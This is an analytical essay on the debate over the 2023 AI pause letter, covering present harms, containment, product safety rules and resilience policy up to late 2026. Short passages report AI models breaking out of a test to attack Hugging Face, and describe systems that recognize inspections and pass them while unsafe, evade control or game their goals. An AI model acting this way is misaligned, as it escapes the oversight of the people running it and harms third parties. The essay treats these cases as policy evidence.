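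Other publications soon made the same claim. *Nature* ran an editorial in June 2023 urging people to stop talking about tomorrow's doomsday when AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how the public debates risk, describes a similarly dismissive piece published in the *Washington Post* a week later.

Supporters of the letter mostly replied that people can worry about both catastrophe and present harms. The Future of Life Institute wrote that these are "not mutually exclusive challenges" and listed its support for measures against present harms, including the EU's AI Act and US action against misleading claims about AI. That record is a fair answer to the charge that the institute doesn't care about present harms, but a weaker answer to the distraction claim, because someone who cares about both problems still has to choose which to emphasize.

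Marcus called either/or thinking "deadly" and wrote, "We can't stop looking at cancer because people die in car accidents." But cancer research and road safety each have their own agencies and budgets. AI policy had very little of either in early 2023, so efforts to address present harms and catastrophic risks were more likely to compete.

Brauner and Chan published a more substantial reply, *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, in TIME later that year. They were defending a different text, a one-sentence statement on extinction from May 2023 for which they had helped collect signatures. They argue that present and future harms have common causes. One is that nobody knows how to build AI that reliably does what its designers intend. For example, an American health system wanted an algorithm to direct care to the patients who needed it most, but the algorithm measured need by past spending. Because the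 health system had spent less on Black patients, the algorithm discriminated against them. Brauner and Chan fear that a far more capable AI with a slightly wrong goal could do far more harm. Another shared cause is competition, which pushes companies to release products before testing them properly.

If present harms and catastrophic risks have the same causes, some remedies should address both. Brauner and Chan propose independent audits, public oversight of computing power and data, human control over critical decisions, and more money for safety and for research on social impacts. Audits are their best example, since auditors have already exposed bias in facial recognition and could also look for signs that a model is evading control. Brauner and Chan admit that the overlap is only partial. Narayanan and Kapoor wanted to tax AI companies to fund the arts, which would help illustrators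 but would not help prevent extinction.

Of these supporters, only Mowshowitz answered Narayanan by name. The institute named no critics in its FAQs, Marcus was arguing with the DAIR statement, and Brauner and Chan were answering objections to the extinction statement. Mowshowitz quoted Narayanan's summary of the post and then dismissed it, paraphrasing the objection as a complaint that the letter's supporters "have the wrong affectations". He took it as proof that people who care about near-term risks would reject the letter's "peace offering". His response explains why he was annoyed but does not refute any of the three premises.

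### Evidence on attention and money

The most careful test of the claim is a set of three experiments from 2024, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi 2025). Hoes and Gilardi recruited 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. Some participants saw five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, some saw five about its immediate harms, and some saw five about its benefits. A control group saw none. The headlines were real ones that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the *New York Times*, so that only the content would differ. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcome was, and how much it would matter.

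People who read about extinction rated AI's ability to cause it about a quarter of a point higher on a five-point scale. Their concern about immediate harms didn't consistently fall. In the first experiment, the extinction headlines made people think AI was slightly more capable of causing those harms. The second experiment gave some evidence of distraction, as people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That difference just missed the usual cutoff for significance after correction for the large number of hypotheses. The third experiment, with 4,800 people, found no such drop, though its results are compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4.

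Participants in every group thought AI was both more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones and more likely to do so. Hoes's own wording was a little more cautious than the paper's title. She said in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

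Experiments like these can't show what happens to funding or legislation. Participants can give every risk the highest rating, but a foundation with a fixed budget or a committee with time for four hearings has to choose among them. The few people who set those budgets and agendas also respond to lobbyists, colleagues and months of news coverage, whereas the participants were members of the public who had read five headlines. And by 2024 the control group had lived through a year of stories about AI and extinction, so comparing the groups wouldn't reveal any distraction those stories had already caused.

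Swoboda and colleagues rely heavily on indicators that Grunewald collected in 2023 for their evidence on funding and laws. That August, the Ford Foundation gave $1.33 million to the Algorithmic Justice League and $1.1 million to DAIR, more than it had given either before. President Biden's executive order on AI that October covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. Google searches for most AI ethics organizations held steady or rose. Narayanan gained Twitter followers faster around the time that existential risk was in the news.

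A few of the indicators support the claim that warnings of catastrophe distract from present harms. When searches about existential risk rose, searches about copyright tended to fall slightly, although copyright covers far more than AI. Three of the four roundtables on risk at Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 dealt with subjects related to existential risk.

In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom considered bills on both present and catastrophic harms from AI. He signed several on deepfakes and other fake content, and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. The vetoed bill had still taken up legislators' time.

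Swoboda and colleagues judge the distraction claim "largely unsupported", while accepting that some distraction is possible. One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute. Their evidence rules out the strongest version of the claim, in which talk of extinction drives everything else off the agenda, but not a milder one. ChatGPT raised interest in every aspect of AI, so grants for work on present harms could have grown but still been smaller than they would have been without the letter. Nobody has found a way to measure that gap, so neither Narayanan and Kapoor nor those who flatly denied their claim could have known they were right.

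The letter's signatories were less distracted from present harms than the post suggests. Struckman and Kupiec emailed 143 of the early signatories, heard back from 37 and interviewed 21. A large majority did not expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter warn of. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" and signed because he thought AI too important to leave to the free market. Most of those interviewed mentioned lost jobs, and several raised misinformation or the power of a few companies. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics in Bristol, was angry about the pay and treatment of people who moderate content for technology firms, a concern very close to one that Narayanan and Kapoor accused the institute of ignoring.

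The sample is small, and signatories with moderate views may have been more eager to explain themselves, but it still counts against the idea that people signed to change the subject. It also shows how much the letter left out. Winfield's signature helped make the institute's warning credible, but the letter doesn't mention moderators.

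## Whether AI calls for a pause or for product safety rules

Finally, Narayanan and Kapoor object to the institute's remedy, which they consider a form of containment. This objection matters even to people who share the institute's fears.

### The case against containment

AI Snake Oil gives four reasons why containment is unlikely to work:

- Language models are orders of magnitude cheaper to build than nuclear weapons or clones, and the cost is falling fast.
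- The know-how is already widespread.
- New abilities no longer come mainly from making models larger. They come from chaining models together and connecting them to other software, so most new risks will arise in the thousands of apps built on existing models.
- Developers can compress models until they run on ordinary computers. A 4-gigabyte model based on Meta's LLaMA, with abilities in the same class as GPT-3's, could run on a 2020 MacBook Air.

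Limiting who builds a model is hard because the cost is low and the know-how is common. Compression also makes it hard to limit who has a copy. The point about apps goes further, because if most new risks come from what people connect to existing models, a pause in training could go as planned and still not prevent them. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that rules should apply to products and their uses, because a search engine, a personal assistant and a medical app can do very different kinds of harm.

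The laptop example isn't evidence against the pause the institute requested, though, because that pause covered only training. A laptop can run a small model that someone else has trained, but nobody could train GPT-4's successor on one. The relevant cost is that of training the next leading model, and we can't learn how many companies can afford it from a comparison with nuclear weapons.

The institute's list of precedents also includes eugenics, which needs no expensive equipment. Societies turned against it because people came to find it abhorrent. So a society can restrain a cheap technology, but this is easier when few people want it, and a great many people wanted ChatGPT. Still, the nuclear comparison, which Narayanan and Kapoor make and the letter doesn't, has some basis. The letter asks for tracking of large pools of computing power, much as nuclear inspectors track uranium.

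The Future of Life Institute, which published the letter, also asked for product safety measures such as liability and audits. Its disagreement with AI Snake Oil is about whether anyone should also intervene before a model exists.

### Why supporters wanted to stop training

In its FAQs, the Future of Life Institute argued that the pause would be practical because only "a very small pool of actors" could train such models, and their training runs could be identified by a computation threshold. Its precedent was Asilomar, where scientists and government experts prohibited some recombinant DNA experiments and designed safety rules for others. The institute could have made more of Asilomar in answering the point about know-how, because many laboratories were able to do the experiments and still held off. But AI companies have strong commercial reasons to hurry, which those biologists mostly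 lacked.

Mowshowitz made the most direct case for stopping training. He called training "by far the most promising bottleneck" for limiting what AI can do, because training a large model is slow and expensive and takes specialized equipment, expertise and good data. He thought a rogue group could manage every later step fairly easily. He saw little hope of controlling what people build on a model like GPT-4, and almost none for one like LLaMA, which was already circulating publicly.

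Mowshowitz agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about a good deal. He even thought that if GPT-4 turned out to be dangerous, the cause would be the plug-ins people attached to it. Narayanan and Kapoor infer that rules must cover the apps, while Mowshowitz infers that once a model is out, it is too late. Who is right depends on whether rules for apps can be enforced against people who have copied a model and don't want to obey.

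Mowshowitz expected the pause itself to do very little. Companies could keep gathering data and improving their methods, so OpenAI could train GPT-5 six months later and get a model with almost six months of improvements. He valued the pause as practice in cooperating. He thought that rivals who had coordinated once would trust each other more when the stakes were higher, and that it would be too late if they waited until coordination no longer seemed premature.

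### The premises in late 2026

Know-how has spread, as Narayanan and Kapoor said it would. Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) calculated from benchmark scores that on 3 December the best of these models, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. In October, Epoch AI had put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. These figures leave out stronger models that companies have not released to the public, so the gap to the true frontier is larger.

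However, the developers that keep up are companies with a lot of computing power, and that part of the institute's argument has held up well. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan deny that AI has a physical bottleneck like enriched uranium, but advanced chips come closer to being one than they acknowledge. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, the United States has since 19 November 2026 required licenses for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, wherever they are located. *The Business Times*, citing unnamed sources, reported that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses access to that computing power entirely.

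Kapoor and Narayanan don't object much to chip controls, which they call "a modest intervention". But they doubt the controls can keep dangerous abilities from spreading, since a rival that takes a year longer to develop those abilities still ends up with them.

The government has also acted on finished models. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published by Lawfare in October 2026, describes a June executive order that set up a "voluntary framework" for giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. Also in June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which came back on 1 July, and OpenAI limited its release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's analysis calls this a licensing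 system in practice.

These events partly support each side. A government can get a closed model off the market quickly, so Mowshowitz's worry about release applies mainly to open-weight models. But Kapoor and Narayanan had warned in May that controls on releases tend to escalate, and had considered the rumored order fairly mild. Within weeks, the government went much further than the order's text.

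The record on model size is also mixed. Size became less important, but apps were only part of what replaced it. OpenAI reported that o1, a model it released in September 2024, improved with more trial-and-error training and more time to think about each question, both of which use computing power. The institute's proposal to measure total computation has therefore held up better than its phrase "larger than GPT-4", though a threshold for training runs still leaves out the computation a model uses to answer questions.

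Narayanan and Kapoor's claim about chaining models together has held up well. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, with hundreds of agents working together over an extended period. Surya Ganguli, a physicist at Stanford, said in Stanford HAI's *Can AI Be Slowed Down?* (2026) that interacting models create "whole new emergent properties" that single models don't have.

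### A six-month pause with followers three months behind

If only the leading labs pause, they delay progress at the frontier by the length of the pause or the length of their lead, whichever is shorter. This assumes that all labs advance at the same speed and that the followers need nothing from the leaders. For example, if the leaders are three months ahead and pause for six months, the followers catch up halfway through and finish the pause three months ahead. The world's best model is then three months less advanced than it would have been, and a longer pause wouldn't increase that delay.

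The result changes if the followers depend on the leaders. Some developers train their models on the output of better ones, a method called distillation. A follower that could improve only this way would catch up with the leaders and then stop improving. Chips also matter. If Moonshot's releases took twice as long, halving its rate of progress, it would need the whole six months to close a three-month gap.

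| Followers during the pause | After three months | After six months | Delay to the world's best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| keep their full speed | level with the leaders | three months ahead | three months |
| can only copy the leaders | level | level | six months |
| advance at half speed for lack of chips | six weeks behind | level | six months |

Real followers are somewhere between these cases, and real leaders would keep making progress, as Mowshowitz pointed out. Unreleased models also make the leaders' true lead longer than three months. The Future of Life Institute wrote in its FAQs that six months was not long enough for others to catch up. That was easier to defend in 2023, when the laptop model that impressed Narayanan and Kapoor was in the class of GPT-3, which OpenAI had introduced almost three years earlier. Even so, with a three-month gap, the claim holds only if the followers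 are short of chips or ideas.

The institute asked for a pause that included "all key actors", not just the leaders. Getting everyone to join is the hard part. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) says he and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, think making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China. They would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, then try very hard to negotiate an international deal. If that failed and China seemed determined to race, they would resume as slowly as they could without losing.

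### What product safety rules can reach

Product safety law avoids the problem of followers because it applies where people use the technology. For example, a regulator can test how often a medical diagnosis app is wrong, require warnings, and order the seller to withdraw it, whether the model inside came from OpenAI or from a free download. This approach suits several of the harms that Narayanan and Kapoor called real, including misplaced trust and assistants that leak their owners' data.

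Product safety rules work less well when no honest seller is involved. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI safety is not a model property* (March 2024), Narayanan and Kapoor explain why the maker of a model can't solve this problem. A phishing email reads like an ordinary email asking someone to click on a link. The harm is in the linked page, which the model has no access to, so a model that refused to write phishing emails would have to refuse to write ordinary ones too. They conclude that the main defenses against misuse must be outside the model, such as email scanners and lists of malicious websites.

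They also doubt that any amount of training computation marks the point where a model becomes dangerous. They say policymakers settled on 10²⁶ operations "rather arbitrarily". They do accept that some safety measures belong in the model itself. For example, it should refuse to produce sexual images of children, because such material is harmful however it is used. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply from May 2024, accepts many of their points but objects to blanket statements about where safety measures belong. Since they already allow exceptions, the two sides are not very far apart.

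The 2024 essay raises a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's own remedy. Product safety law depends on holding someone responsible, and they admit that nobody understands well how to divide liability for misuse. They suggest requiring anyone who hosts a model to monitor and report misuse, but say this won't be enough. They think developers have a moral duty to bear some of the cost, but that no legal tool exists to make them.

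*Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* (Korzekwa, 2023) had raised a deeper objection two months before the letter. Product rules assume that an inspector can test a finished product and that it does no harm until someone releases it. Korzekwa, writing for the research group AI Impacts, doubts both assumptions for advanced AI. In one of his examples, a researcher tested simulated organisms in isolation and removed any that had started to reproduce faster. The organisms evolved to recognize the test and stop reproducing until it was over. An AI system that learned to recognize inspections could pass them even if it were unsafe.

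The Hugging Face attack did harm before release. It happened during a test, so a rule that takes effect when a product goes on sale would not have covered it. Korzekwa accepts that product rules could be part of a larger system, and Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 essay is compatible with his worry. They wrote mainly about people who misuse AI and said their argument applied less strongly to accidents and to models that game their goals.

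### From product safety to resilience

By 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor were putting less weight on product rules and more on resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, makes resilience their overarching approach to catastrophic risks. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect its effects to take decades because companies must build products and then change how they work. On this view, people have time to adapt, and drastic measures meant for a superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

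Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in the May 2026 essay that the slow spread of AI doesn't protect anyone from misuse, because an attacker can use a new model on the day it comes out. The effect then depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from the model. They cite automated tools that for years have been better than any human at finding software flaws. These tools were free to everyone, and defenders gained more because they had deeper access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan want to give defenders the same advantage with AI by helping hospitals, schools and power grid operators find their own weaknesses, and by screening orders for synthetic DNA.

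They call a government intervention "extraordinary" to the extent that it restricts people before any harm has been shown, burdens those who didn't cause the harm, and bypasses the normal lawmaking process. A moratorium like the one the institute requested would meet at least the first two criteria. They fear that keeping advanced AI out of the wrong hands would eventually mean restricting open-weight models and perhaps the movement of researchers. It would also leave society dependent on a single barrier, which could fail if one discovery made training cheaper.

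Kapoor and Narayanan's strongest evidence is the short lead of closed models. If restrictions provide only a few months' delay, they argue, defenders need to be ready when it ends. But a few months would help defenders, and Kapoor and Narayanan themselves accept that testing before release could give defenders time to prepare. The institute wanted a pause for much the same reason, so the two sides disagree more about the drawbacks of a delay than about whether it helps.

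Resilience also shifts costs away from AI companies. In 2023 Kapoor and Narayanan wanted to regulate AI products and tax the companies that made them. In 2026 they count it as an advantage that resilience "does not impose costs on AI companies", which means taxpayers and hospitals would pay much of the bill. They also acknowledge that resilience needs many agencies to work together, which they describe as a weakness of the federal government. Even transparency and auditing, which they say both camps support, had led to no concrete federal action.

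### Hendrycks's indefinite pause

Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, who stood by the letter in 2023, draws the opposite conclusion from the same political failure. At the DealBook Summit in New York on 18 November 2026, he said that he used to favor narrow technical rules but that the companies had blocked them for years. "We're going to need a more blunt intervention," he said, according to Constantin's *Dan Hendrycks calls for a pause on frontier AI* (2026).

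Hendrycks wants to stop the biggest training runs indefinitely. He would exempt narrow systems, such as voice models and AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Companies could keep selling access to their existing models, and would spend the pause making those models more reliable and secure and helping to patch critical infrastructure. Kapoor and Narayanan also want critical infrastructure patched, but they would let training continue in the meantime. Hendrycks doesn't trust anyone to finish the patching in time.

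Max Hodak, a co-founder of Neuralink who was on the same panel, said that enforcing a ban would take "an exhaustive surveillance state". That overstates what the first years of a pause would require. The biggest training runs need huge data centers full of scarce chips, which inspectors can find without monitoring private communications. But if better methods let people train equally capable models with less computing power, the limit on computing power would have to keep falling, and inspectors would have to check more and more people. This problem is much greater for an indefinite pause than for the six-month pause proposed in 2023.

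Few people inside the industry have gone as far as Hendrycks. In July 2026, employees of several AI companies asked Washington to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing AI development, but they did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Fortune (2026) that "they don't want a pause". Their wish to have the option of one is closer to Mowshowitz's case for the original letter than to Hendrycks's demand, because they considered the ability to coordinate worth building early.

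The signatories were especially worried about AI systems that design their own successors faster than anyone can understand or control them. In a keynote that month, published as AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan called his normal technology framework correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through AI that improves itself. He added that he wasn't very worried about this. In August, Narayanan and Kapoor reported early evidence from two case studies that AI agents couldn't yet do open-ended AI research.

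That is a reasonable basis for a forecast but a risky one for a policy, because models have kept improving quickly since August. If Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong about self-improvement, they may find out too late for hospitals or governments to prepare, since resilience takes years to build. Hendrycks could also be wrong, in which case the world gives up years of better medicine and software to prevent something that wasn't going to happen.
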